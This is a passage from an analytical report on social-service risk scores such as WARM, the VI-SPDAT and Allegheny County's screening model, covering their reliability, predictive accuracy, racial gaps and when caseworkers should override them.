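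The same workers also wrote case notes, so researchers can compare two accounts of a family by the same person. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for 2,000 Washington cases. An earlier research team had already turned the notes into numbers, rating physical abuse to the head, for example, from 1 (no marks) to 6 (permanent disability or death).

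WARM ratings run from 0 for no risk to 5 for high risk. Washington fully investigated cases rated 3 or more, while lower-rated cases got an investigation in which nobody had to meet the child or the caregiver. Saxena and colleagues used the same threshold to look for clear contradictions between the ratings and the notes. They counted a risk as missing from the form if the notes explicitly described it at level 3 or above but the worker had entered "no risk". They counted a risk as overstated if the notes explicitly ruled it out but the worker had rated it 3 or above.

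| Item | Risk in the notes, "no risk" on the form | No risk in the notes, 3 or above on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic stress or hardship | 27.2% | – |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0% | – |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child's difficult behaviour | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Caregiver does not recognise the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
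| Medical evidence of physical injury | 9.5% | – |
| Unable to protect self | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The first column of figures is a percentage of the cases where the notes described the risk, and the second is a percentage of the cases where the notes ruled it out. So in almost a third of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form showed no such risk. WARM already had an item for the home, so the agency could not have solved the problem by adding one.

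The item on self-protection showed the opposite pattern. In 45 percent of the cases where the notes ruled out that risk, workers rated it moderate or higher on the form. This may be because workers rate any toddler as unable to protect themselves, then explain in the notes that this particular toddler is safe. If so, both entries were reasonable, but an algorithm given only the rating would have registered a risk without the note explaining that the child was safe.

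Saxena and colleagues warn that these percentages do not measure WARM's accuracy, since nobody independently established which account was right. A worker may have written the notes later and misremembered, or the risk may have changed in between. Sometimes the two records described different things. A worker might rate sexual abuse as high risk because it had happened, but write in the notes that the child was no longer in danger because the mother had acted to protect them. The table also gives no case counts, so the 25 percent for sexual abuse could come from a handful of children.

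Even so, the study is good evidence that ratings and notes are not interchangeable. Each also covered risks that the other did not. This may not have hurt anyone in Washington, where workers were supposed to combine the ratings with their own judgement of the case. The danger is greater when developers build a model from the ratings without the notes.

### The argument against scores, step by step

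Critics usually present oversimplification as a reason to think that scores lead to worse decisions. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. A score leaves out facts about the case.
2. Some of those facts matter to the decision.
3. The person who decides does not put them back.
4. So decisions get worse.

A score that leaves things out can still give a worker more information than they would otherwise have had. In Allegheny County, for example, the score adds family history to the caller's account. This defense holds where an agency adds a score to what staff already had, but it fails where the scoring procedure replaces a fuller conversation, as when a surveyor followed the VI-SPDAT manual and politely interrupted a client who had started to explain.

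Some of what a score omits may be better left out, because much of it comes from case notes, which carry their writers' prejudices. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022), another study of caseworkers' notes, cautions that they rest on workers' impressions and could bias decisions. In health records, *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) reports that social workers' notes had the highest rates of both stigmatising language and wording that casts doubt on what patients say. Social workers may write more than other staff about drug use and family conflict, which would explain some of this. Even so, a family might be better off if the next official doesn't see a note calling the mother "manipulative".

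This objection also applies to ratings, which come from the same people. Saxena and colleagues fitted a model to the Washington data to see which WARM items were associated with a higher overall risk to the child. Parents' cooperation with the agency had the largest effect, with each step towards "uncooperative" associated with about 52 percent higher odds of higher risk. Caseworkers scored that item without input from parents. A mother who disliked a rude or disorganised worker could therefore get a worse rating, and a reader who saw only the number could not find out why. In a note, the worker might at least have written what the mother said.

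It also helps to separate facts in the notes that someone can check, such as "the grandmother moved in on Monday", from the writer's judgements, such as "the mother is manipulative". Possible prejudice is a reason to distrust the judgements, but it gives an agency little reason to ignore the facts.

Whether the decision-maker considers facts the score leaves out depends partly on the rules. A screener using an advisory tool can take the grandmother into account if they know about her, and Saxena and colleagues cite research in which Allegheny County's screeners did use such knowledge to depart from the tool. An assessor bound by the Australian classification cannot change the level of home care, however much they know. Even when the rules allow discretion, workers can consider only what they know or think to ask about.

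The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. Lost facts make some decisions worse, but a score may improve others by drawing attention to a history that workers overlook. Suppose screeners working without a score make 200 mistakes in 1,000 reports. With a score, they avoid 100 of those mistakes but make 50 new ones because the score left out something important. They now make 150 mistakes, which is an improvement if the mistakes are equally serious. They may not be, since a needless visit to a family is a smaller error than leaving a child in danger.

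To show that scores make decisions worse overall, a critic therefore has to count both the mistakes that scores prevent and the new ones they cause. Examples of lost context cover only the new ones. The families affected by the 50 new mistakes would still have a fair complaint, especially if one phone call would have turned up the missing fact.

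## How well vulnerability and risk scores measure and predict

If scores often lose facts that matter, researchers should be able to count the resulting errors. They look for these errors by testing a score's reliability, validity and predictive accuracy. A reliable score comes out the same when a second worker assesses the same person, or when the same worker repeats the assessment before anything has changed. A valid score tracks what it is meant to measure, such as vulnerability. A score predicts accurately if people who later experience an event such as a return to homelessness tend to score higher than people who don't.

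A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. But a score can hardly be valid for an individual client unless it is also reliable. If Dana's total depends on who asks the questions, it can't be a good measure of what she needs.

### The same person, assessed twice

*Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* (Brown and colleagues, 2018) examines records of 1,495 people in one Midwestern American community who took the VI-SPDAT between 2014 and 2016. Of the people who took it twice, 89 percent got a different total the second time, according to the researchers' summary, *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (Homeless Hub, 2018).

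That figure may overstate the problem, because it counts a one-point change the same as a ten-point change, and some people's lives had changed between assessments. But one point can move a client into another band, as it would have for Marcus. Brown and colleagues suspected that assessors had too little training, that clients were reluctant to admit embarrassing things, and that some workers altered answers to get their clients housed.

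*Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), by the American housing charity NLIHC, summarises a study of assessments in Utah from 2014 to 2022. Scores were more consistent when the same provider did both of a client's assessments than when a different provider did the second. Clients' lives presumably changed about as much in either case, so some of the inconsistency probably came from the assessors. But a worker who remembers a client's earlier answers may repeat them, which would make the score look more reliable than it is. Consistency fell most when six months to a year had passed between assessments, yet agencies commonly reassess people only once a year.

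The Utah researchers also tested whether the items on each form tended to rise and fall together. They did in the full SPDAT, but much less in the VI-SPDAT. This is a weaker criticism of the short form, because separate hardships on a list don't have to be correlated. Heart failure and rent arrears, for example, can both make people vulnerable without tending to happen to the same people.

### Whether the points measure need

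Nobody can measure vulnerability directly, so researchers compare the score with other evidence of need. Petry and colleagues describe a North Carolina study in which 197 chronically homeless adults took established tests for post-traumatic stress, physical health, mental health and substance use. Their VI-SPDAT answers were only weakly related to the test results. On some questions in the Midwestern data, people with a health condition came out as less vulnerable overall, the opposite of what the questions were meant to show.

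Workers in Los Angeles had little faith in the VI-SPDAT either. USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) surveyed 45 providers at 18 agencies. Only 13 percent thought the tool worked "very well" for White clients, and 6 percent for Black clients. The survey was small, and workers may dislike a tool for many reasons, but the low rating even for White clients shows that their complaint was clearly about more than race.

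### Predicting who returns to homelessness

A common measure of predictive accuracy is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Suppose five people move into housing. Two of them, with scores of 9 and 6, later become homeless again. The other three, with scores of 8, 5 and 4, do not. There are six ways to pair someone who returned with someone who didn't:

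| Returned | Stayed housed: 8 | Stayed housed: 5 | Stayed housed: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9** | Right order | Right order | Right order |
| **6** | Wrong order | Right order | Right order |

The score puts five of the six pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a score of 9 means a 10 percent risk or a 50 percent risk.

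Brown and colleagues found that VI-SPDAT totals did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, although people with higher scores returned somewhat more often. The type of housing a person got was a better predictor of return.

Petry and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 11,036 people in 16 communities, and did find that each extra point was associated with 19 percent higher odds of returning to homelessness within a year. About 33 percent of people who scored 8 or more returned, compared with 15 percent of those who scored 4 to 7. Despite this difference between the groups, the score is poor at distinguishing individuals who will return from those who won't. The results reported for each score imply an AUC of only about 0.58.

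This is partly because communities acted on the scores by giving most high scorers permanent supportive housing. That housing helps people stay housed, so a successful placement could make a high score look like a wrong prediction. Among people who got only rapid re-housing, the same calculation gives an AUC of about 0.75.

Much of that higher figure comes from a jump at the cut-off. In rapid re-housing, 14.4 percent of people who scored 7 returned, against 48.8 percent of those who scored 8. One more point of need is unlikely to triple the risk, so communities may have treated people above the cut-off differently in some other way. The data, which OrgCode supplied, also look odd in places. For 96.4 percent of people, the answer about developmental disabilities was the same as the answer about being forced or tricked into doing things.

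The Los Angeles researchers avoided some of these problems. They linked 71,747 assessments to county records for the next two years and adjusted for the effect of any housing people received. They counted a person as vulnerable if the records showed a visit to a county hospital, psychiatric crisis care, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosis of a substance use disorder, or death. By that standard, the VI-SPDAT was "not much more accurate than a random guess".

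### Lower scores for Black clients

Several studies have found that White people get higher VI-SPDAT scores than people of colour. Petry and colleagues cite an analysis of four communities in which people of colour were 32 percent less likely to get a high score. That gap alone doesn't prove bias, since groups of homeless people may differ in how much help they need. To test for bias, researchers have to compare people with similar needs.

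Cronley (2020), in *Invisible intersectionality in measuring vulnerability among individuals experiencing homelessness*, compared women's vulnerability scores with their reports of trauma. Black and White women were similarly likely to report that trauma or abuse had made them homeless, but White women consistently scored higher. The White women could, however, have had greater needs other than trauma.

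The Los Angeles study is stronger evidence because it compared scores with what happened to people afterwards. It estimated how often people who later had one of the recorded crises had not been scored as vulnerable. This rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for Black clients than for White clients, and 3.2 points higher for Latino clients than for White clients. One weakness is that the crises included jail bookings. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the gap between Black and White clients reflects policing rather than unrecognised need.

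In *Chronically Inaccurate?*, Rehn (2026) analysed 57,767 records from Utah from 2014 to 2022, covering the short and full tools for single adults and families. People of colour, men, older adults and veterans scored lower than their White, female, younger and non-veteran counterparts. People of colour who did not get housing also had one of the highest rates of return to shelter, which is hard to reconcile with their lower scores.

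The results from the 16 communities are more mixed. After accounting for people's answers and the housing they received, Black people were no more likely than White people to become homeless again. Native Americans had 70 percent higher odds of becoming homeless again, though the sample included only 117 of them. The answers therefore don't seem to have understated Black clients' risk in those communities, at least among people who had found housing.

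The tool could disadvantage Black clients in at least two ways. First, it gives points for circumstances that White people reported more often in the four-community analysis, such as sleeping on the streets and substance use. Second, Black clients may have less reason to trust the person asking. Rice and Young (2025) report in *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* that community advisers in Los Angeles worried that clients from marginalised groups were losing points by hiding drug use, time in jail and violence they had suffered.

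Fackler and Cronley (2025), in *The Reliability and Validity of the VI-Spdat*, reviewed nine studies and concluded that the tool lacked stability, reliability and validity. This fairly summarizes most of the evidence, but it is too strong on prediction, where Petry and colleagues did find a weak relationship.

### The end of support, and what came next

Some communities stopped using the VI-SPDAT before its makers began to phase it out. Hennepin County (2020), which includes Minneapolis, voted to drop it in March 2020, citing the four-community analysis and feedback from its own assessors. In December 2020, OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right* announced "the beginning of the end" of the tool and said the firm would no longer promote or defend it. CAEH's *Triage and Assessment Tools*, guidance from a Canadian homelessness organisation, says support for the last version would stop at the end of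 2022.

In a follow-up in January 2021, OrgCode agreed that it had not designed the tool with racial or gender equity in mind, but it blamed many of the bad results on communities for using a quick triage survey to make final decisions. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the survey sent people to the wrong housing, but a weaker one against the evidence on race, because a triage survey that gives Black clients too few points will also send too few of them for a full assessment.

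OrgCode also said that every time it tried to include race or gender as a factor, lawyers or other advisers warned it that this would violate American fair housing law. The Los Angeles team reduced the racial gap in missed cases by keeping 19 of the questionnaire's own items and changing their weights. The gap fell from 5.9 to 0.7 points for Black clients and from 3.2 to 0.2 for Latino clients. According to Rice and Young, the city's homelessness authority has moved to use the revised tool, but its effect on who gets housing is still unknown.

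No single tool has replaced the VI-SPDAT. Portland, Oregon, now uses a shorter local questionnaire, described in Multnomah County's *The Multnomah Services and Screening Tool (MSST)*. The Ohio Balance of State Continuum of Care, which covers most of Ohio outside the big cities, announced its own replacement in *Common Assessment Tool Transition Announcement* (2025). San Diego was still using the VI-SPDAT in January 2025 as the last part of a longer triage process, according to RTFH's *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025).

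Calgary has replaced its scored assessment with one that has more open-ended questions and no number for ranking clients (Falvo, 2026, *Developing a new Coordinated Entry Tool*). A committee matches people to housing. Falvo, who helped develop the new assessment, gives racial, cultural, age and gender bias in numerical scores as a reason for the change. Nobody has yet shown that the committee's decisions are less biased.

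Seattle's experience suggests that dropping a bad score doesn't solve the problem. In October 2020, the Seattle area stopped using the VI-SPDAT to rank people (Regan 2026, *Coordinated Entry Assessment Pilot Project*). Since April 2023 it has ranked them first by how long they say they have been homeless, then by whether they are fleeing violence, and then by whether they are sleeping outside. Regan, who manages the system, says this rule is inequitable, relies on self-report, and ignores pregnancy and illness. In May 2026 the area was developing a two-stage assessment that would ask detailed health questions only of people who seem to need permanent supportive housing.

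### Predicting what happens to families

The VI-SPDAT's poor record might be due to how little data a seven-minute survey can collect. Researchers have also tried to predict people's lives with far more data.

The best-known attempt to predict life outcomes is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction, and material hardship such as going without food or being unable to pay bills.

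The organisers scored predictions with R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for a model that predicts perfectly. The best models reached only about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. This is good evidence that more data and more complex models may add little, at least for outcomes six years away.

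An English experiment used records much closer to those that social workers have. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, built models for four local authorities and reported the results in *Machine Learning in Children's Services* (2020). None of the models met the standard the researchers had set in advance. On average, the models missed four out of five children who went on to have the outcome they were predicting, and were wrong about six out of ten times when they flagged a child.

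Child-welfare scores in the United States have been better predictors. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model...* (2020), Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues applied Allegheny County's model to past reports and compared the children's scores with their hospital records. Children with the highest scores went to hospital with injuries about three times as often as children with low scores, and with injuries from abuse roughly ten times as often.

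Hospital staff recorded these injuries independently of the removals that the model predicts, so a score that reflected only the agency's habits would probably not have tracked the injuries so well. But most of the children with the highest scores had no recorded injury from abuse, which means a score can identify a group in much greater danger and still be wrong about most of the children in it.

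The Allegheny and Fragile Families results are compatible because the prediction tasks are different. A hotline model only has to sort reports into higher and lower risk over the next two years, and it can use a family's recent history with the same agencies. The Fragile Families task included predicting an individual teenager's grades from a survey six years earlier.

### Why a score gets someone wrong

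A score can be wrong because the questionnaire is bad, because context is missing or because something happens that nobody could foresee. An agency can improve its questionnaire or find out more about its clients, but it can't prevent errors caused by unforeseeable events.

The Los Angeles team found a better way to score the same VI-SPDAT answers, and its 19-item version was 11 percent more accurate than the original. Some of the VI-SPDAT's errors therefore came from how it weighted answers, not from facts it had failed to collect. But the improvement was modest. If the AUC started at 0.55, for example, an 11 percent rise would take it to only 0.61.

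Better questions and training may also make scores more reliable. In Utah, the full SPDAT was more reliable than the short form, and its assessors had more training. DESC, a Seattle homelessness organisation, reports that outside researchers found strong reliability and validity in its Vulnerability Assessment Tool. That result suggests that scores can be reliable, though DESC has an interest in it.

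Researchers can test for missing context by adding the missing facts and seeing whether predictions improve. The English researchers tried this with information extracted from social workers' written reports and assessments, and it did not improve their models. This is some evidence against the idea that the case notes contain the important facts. But software in 2020 was fairly poor at reading text, and the social workers may not have written those facts down.

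Interviews can reveal circumstances that no record contains. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study to find out why the models had failed. They distinguished errors that a better model could fix from errors that would remain even with the best possible use of the available data. Some of the remaining errors came from things the survey measured badly or could have asked about but didn't. Others came from events that happened after the survey.

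Suppose a mother with steady work and no history of trouble is badly hurt in a car crash, loses her job and is evicted. A worker could not have foreseen this by questioning her a year earlier. Suppose instead that she is evicted because her brother stops paying half the rent, and that he had already warned her when she met the worker. The worker could have found this out by asking about the rent. A low score would be wrong in both cases, but only the second is an example of lost context.

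The difference also affects whether to rely on scores or caseworkers. An experienced caseworker can't predict a car crash next year any better than a model can, so unforeseeable events are no reason to prefer the caseworker. Missing context is a reason to prefer the caseworker only if they would have known about the brother, or asked.

### Scores compared with unaided workers

An AUC of 0.58 is poor, but whether a community should stop using the score depends on how well workers would rank the same clients without it. If they would reach only 0.54, dropping the score would make the ranking worse. If they would reach 0.70, the community should probably drop it, even if it could improve the questionnaire a little.

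The Los Angeles researchers said that the VI-SPDAT might still be better than no tool, because workers' own biases could lead them to misjudge who is vulnerable, but they did not test this. Moses and Oliva (2022) make a similar argument in *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward*. They say that when caseworkers had complete discretion, a person's chance of housing could depend largely on which caseworker they got. That is a serious problem, but it doesn't show how often those caseworkers were wrong.

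In the English pilots, too, the standard that the researchers set in advance could not show whether social workers reading the same files would have done better than the models. A model that is wrong about six in ten of the children it flags can still do much better than chance. If only one child in 20 has the outcome, picking children at random would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

A fair comparison of workers and the tool would give both the same cases, record their rankings before anyone acts on them, and then track what happens to the clients. Workers would be allowed to talk to the clients, since their main advantage is supposed to be that they can ask further questions. The comparison would also include a simple rule, such as ranking people by time spent homeless. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a model with four variables predicted nearly as well as models using thousands, so a long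 questionnaire might be no better than a rule that takes a minute to apply and requires no questions about a person's trauma.

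## Professional judgement and the case for limiting it

Whether workers would do better without a score depends on their professional judgement, the trained weighing of a particular case. For example, a screener who takes a call about a bruise on a four-month-old baby knows from training that babies who can't yet crawl rarely bruise themselves. The screener therefore asks who was looking after the baby and whether a doctor has seen the bruise, then considers the answers alongside what the agency already knows about the family. The screener could explain each step to a supervisor, who might disagree with it.

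Discretion is different from judgement. If the agency requires screeners to screen in every report of an injured baby, a screener has no discretion over such a report but can still judge it well or badly. A screener with complete discretion could decide without using any judgement, for example by tossing a coin.

Intuition is quicker than judgement and harder to explain. An experienced screener may sense, without knowing why, that a caller is hiding something. The feeling may be right, and it becomes part of a professional judgement once the screener follows it up with a question. Personal preference is unrelated to the purpose of the service. A shelter worker acts on personal preference when they recommend a polite client for an apartment over a rude client who is sicker.

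An agency often sees only the final decision, so it can't easily tell whether a worker used good judgement or acted on personal preference. If managers restrict discretion to prevent workers from acting on their preferences, they also restrict good judgement. Those who favour limits think the loss is justified, because even trained judgement is often less accurate than a formula.

### Formulas against experts

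The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic argument for formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He distinguished clinical prediction, in which a person combines the facts of a case in their head, from statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them and always gives the same answer for the same facts. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023) explains that Meehl compared human forecasters with statistical models that had the same information. He found about 20 such comparisons and concluded that they strongly favoured the formulas.

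Later reviews mostly agree with him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites another review, covering psychology, medicine, forensics and finance, that found a consistent but small advantage for formulas of 0.12 standard deviations. Even a small advantage could matter to an agency that handles thousands of reports a year.

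A formula can predict better than an expert who has the same facts. One likely reason is that people are inconsistent. A screener who normally takes three earlier reports seriously may overlook them at the end of a long shift, but a formula counts them every time. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, reviewed studies in which researchers worked out how a judge usually weighed the facts, turned those weights into a formula, and used it in place of the judge. The formulas contained only the judges' own habits, yet they predicted better than the judges did, and the advantage was larger where the outcome was objective.

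Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, argued that even formulas with rough weights, such as weights chosen by intuition, can beat clinical judgement when the facts and the outcome are all numbers. The VI-SPDAT's one-point items are roughly weighted in this way. But rough weights work only if the items are related to the outcome, and the VI-SPDAT's poor record suggests that many of its items are not closely related to need.

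The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from this research that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and sometimes to replace their own judgement with a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve".

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), a review of medical research, notes that earlier studies found formulas more accurate than clinicians even when the clinicians gathered whatever information they preferred. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that asking more questions will be enough to make caseworkers more accurate than a score. It also weakens the objection that these comparisons are unfair because a person's main advantage is being able to ask about things the formula leaves out.

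The same review also gives reasons for caution. Many earlier reviews pooled results from fields as different as finance and education, which makes them hard to apply to a particular kind of medical decision, let alone to child protection. More recent research has found that simple rules of thumb, meant to describe how people think, are sometimes more accurate than statistical models. Individual formulas can also be poor, even if formulas generally predict better than people. The Los Angeles researchers who tested the VI-SPDAT found it barely better than guessing, so an experienced shelter worker might well predict better.

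These studies also concern only prediction. A caseworker has to judge how large a risk is and decide what to do about it, and they can't use a formula for the chance of removal to work out whether a parenting class would help.

*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes a compromise that several scholars have proposed, in which people choose the facts that matter and a formula combines them. In social services, workers often supply the facts too, as they did in Washington when they rated parents' cooperation. A formula may therefore remove judgement from the final decision but still rely heavily on the judgement workers use when they fill in the form.

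### The same score, different screeners

The other main argument for limiting judgement is that similar families should get similar treatment. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this using 28,736 reports to Allegheny County's hotline between December 2016 and December 2019. They left out reports where the law or agency rules gave screeners no choice, such as formal allegations of abuse.

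The researchers compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the county introduced its risk score, with 16 junior screeners, who had started afterwards. Another 49 screeners were temporary staff. The groups handled reports with nearly the same average score, about 13 out of 20. They then adjusted for the score, the type of allegation, the ages of the people involved, the month, the supervisor and other details.

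Senior screeners still screened in more reports than junior screeners. The average screen-in rate across all staff was 42 percent. The estimated gap between the two groups was almost 10 percentage points at the lowest score, about 6 points at a score of 13 and about 4 points at a score of 20. It narrowed because junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point went with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in their chance of screening in a report, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners.

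A family's chance of an investigation therefore seems to depend partly on who answers the phone, even when the score is the same. But senior screeners may have received calls that were more worrying and looked the same only in the records. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to more experienced staff, and the data did not include details such as the caller's tone or background noise.

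The study also can't show which group decided better, because Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable record of which children had been maltreated. Senior screeners may notice dangers that newer staff miss, or they may be too cautious. The result is good evidence that screening is inconsistent, but if an agency made everyone screen like the less accurate group, its decisions would become more consistent and less accurate.

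### Broken legs

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, field and personality gives a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would abandon that estimate.

The broken leg is a good reason for an override because it is not in the formula, anyone can check it, and it almost rules out a cinema visit. It is also rare, so few professors in the data would have had one, and the formula could hardly account for its effect. A child-welfare equivalent is a violent father who had just begun a long prison sentence when someone reported him.

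*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, studied a model that received no information about the current allegation. In the paper's examples, a child with no history of reports might therefore have a low score even if the caller made a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate. Another child might have a high score because of a long history, although the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

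In both cases a worker should set the score aside, but broken legs, Meehl's example, are rare, while every report contains an allegation. If a model leaves out something that matters in every case, the agency shouldn't rely on workers to notice an exception each time. It should add the missing fact to the model or write a separate rule for it, as the state had done for sexual abuse.

People too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact missing from the score that justifies overriding it. Every family is unusual in some way, and a worker who has met them will know dozens of details that are not in the score. Most of these details do little to predict what will happen next. A mother who has kept her kitchen spotless for the visit may impress the caseworker, but plenty of neglected children live in clean houses. Other details are already in the score. A worker who raises a family's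 risk because of three earlier reports that the score includes is counting them twice.

Experience may not correct this, because workers get little feedback. A screener who screens out a report often never learns what happened to the child. The cases they hear about are likely to be disasters, whose warning signs look obvious afterwards. *Using risk factor statistics in decision-making* (2020), a paper on risk assessment in social work, notes that the media often criticise social workers for failing to predict harm despite such "obvious" signs. Many families have the same signs and come to no harm, but nobody reports on them.

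Research comparing experts with formulas suggests that experts often mistake irrelevant details for "broken legs", the unusual facts that justify overriding a formula. If experts could reliably tell the two apart, they should have beaten the formulas when they were free to collect their own information, but they usually didn't.

### How accurate overrides have to be

Suppose a tool recommends screening each of 1,000 reports in or out, and 800 of its recommendations are right. Workers override 100 of the 1,000 recommendations. Because there are only two options, each override either corrects a mistake by the tool or creates a new one.

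If 60 of the 100 overrides replace wrong recommendations, workers fix 60 mistakes and make 40 new ones, so the number of right decisions rises from 800 to 820. If only 30 do, workers fix 30 mistakes and make 70 new ones, and the number falls to 760.

| Overrides of wrong recommendations | Overrides of right recommendations | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 820 |
| 50 | 50 | 800 |
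| 30 | 70 | 760 |
| 20 | 80 | 740 |

More generally, let n be the number of overrides and p the share that hit wrong recommendations. Workers fix np mistakes and make n(1 − p) new ones, so the number of right decisions changes by

np − n(1 − p) = n(2p − 1)

Overrides increase the number of right decisions only if more than half of them reverse wrong recommendations, however accurate the tool is. If exactly half do, the number does not change.

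The last row of the table shows what would happen if workers picked 100 cases to override at random. Since the tool is wrong in one case out of five, they would catch 20 mistakes. Workers who catch 30 are clearly better than chance at spotting the tool's mistakes, but they still make its decisions worse because they also override 70 correct recommendations. To improve on the tool, caseworkers need to know something the score leaves out and also know when that knowledge is strong enough to act on.

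A more accurate tool makes the standard harder to meet. If 950 of the 1,000 recommendations were right, only 50 would be wrong, and workers who overrode 100 cases would have to catch all 50 just to break even.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The break-even of one half applies only when all mistakes are equally bad. That is rarely true in child protection, where a missed danger can end in a child's death, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out.

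Suppose a missed harm is k times as bad as a needless investigation, and let p be the probability that an override is correct. The break-even value of p depends on the direction of the override. When a worker screens in a report that the tool would have screened out, a correct override prevents a missed harm, a gain of k, and an incorrect one causes a needless investigation, a loss of 1. These overrides break even when pk = 1 − p, so p = 1/(k + 1). When a worker screens out a report that the tool would have screened in, a correct override avoids a needless investigation, a gain of 1, and an incorrect one misses a harm, a loss of k. These break even when p = k(1 − p), so p = k/(k + 1).

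| How much worse a missed harm is | Break-even for screening in against the tool | Break-even for screening out against the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times as bad | 20% | 80% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 90% |

The workers who were right in only 30 of their 100 overrides may still have done more good than harm if a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless investigation. Count each needless investigation as 1 and each missed harm as 9. If all 100 overrides screened reports in, they prevented 30 missed harms, a benefit of 270, and caused 70 needless investigations, a harm of 70. The overrides were then worth making even though they reduced the number of right decisions. If all 100 screened reports out, they prevented 30 needless investigations, a benefit of 30, but caused 70 missed harms, a harm of 630. An agency could therefore reasonably let screeners send a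 report for investigation on a modest suspicion but require strong evidence before they dismiss one that the tool has flagged.

It is easy to push this argument too far, because most missed harms are not deaths and needless investigations also do damage. If a missed harm were a thousand times as bad as a needless investigation, almost any suspicion would justify investigating. In UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, the social work researcher Megan Feely says that it feels safe to err towards flagging too many families, but that repeated mistakes make people lose trust in the system. The article describes the burden on wrongly investigated families as largely invisible, whereas a child's death brings publicity and blame. Workers may therefore protect themselves by screening in more reports than they would if they considered only the families.

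It is therefore better for an agency to decide openly how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm, instead of leaving each screener to guess. It should also set the tool's cut-off accordingly. Otherwise workers will keep having to override the tool for the same reason.

### One risk assessment in two states

Feely and her colleague Emily Bosk compared two American states whose agencies gave workers very different amounts of freedom to depart from similar risk scores (Bosk and Feely, 2020, *The goldilocks problem*). Both states used the risk assessment from Structured Decision Making, a set of tools for child-welfare decisions. The worker fills in a checklist on matters such as earlier reports, the main caregiver's drug use and mental health, and whether a child is medically fragile. The answers put the family in one of four risk categories, from low to intensive.

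The designers meant workers to combine the assessment result with their own judgement. But one state required workers to base decisions on the result, while the other required them to complete the assessment but had no clear policy on how to use it. An earlier conference abstract, Bosk's *The Goldilocks Problem* (2017), gives figures from interviews with 35 workers in the strict state and 31 in the flexible one.

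| | Strict state | Flexible state |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the score | Determined what happened in confirmed cases | Workers completed it, but policy did not specify its role |
| Effect on decisions | Largely standardised the procedure | Most workers reported little or no effect |
| Workers' views | About two-thirds broadly dissatisfied, and one-third ignored the policy entirely | Satisfied with how they worked |

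Neither state got what the designers intended. In the flexible state, the assessment was mostly extra paperwork, and any gain in consistency was lost. In the strict state, workers' lack of a say contributed to burnout and made it harder to keep staff. UConn Today reports that some workers there raised or lowered the score by changing their entries to get the decision they thought was right. Others escalated cases against families they would probably not have considered at risk. Feely gives the example of a parent who takes antidepressants and has an autistic child. Both facts could raise the family's risk category, and the parent can't sensibly change either.

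Bosk and Feely trace the difference to the tool's design and state policy rather than to individual workers. The designers gave very little guidance on what to do when the score and the worker disagree, so each state had to write its own rule. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from policies and interviews with workers. Satisfied workers may still make poor decisions, and the researchers did not measure which state protected children better.

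When workers change answers to get the score they want, it is harder to find out whether overrides help. An agency can later check whether an open override was right, but a changed answer leaves a score and a decision that agree, so the agency has no way of knowing that the worker disagreed.

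## What caseworkers do when they see a score

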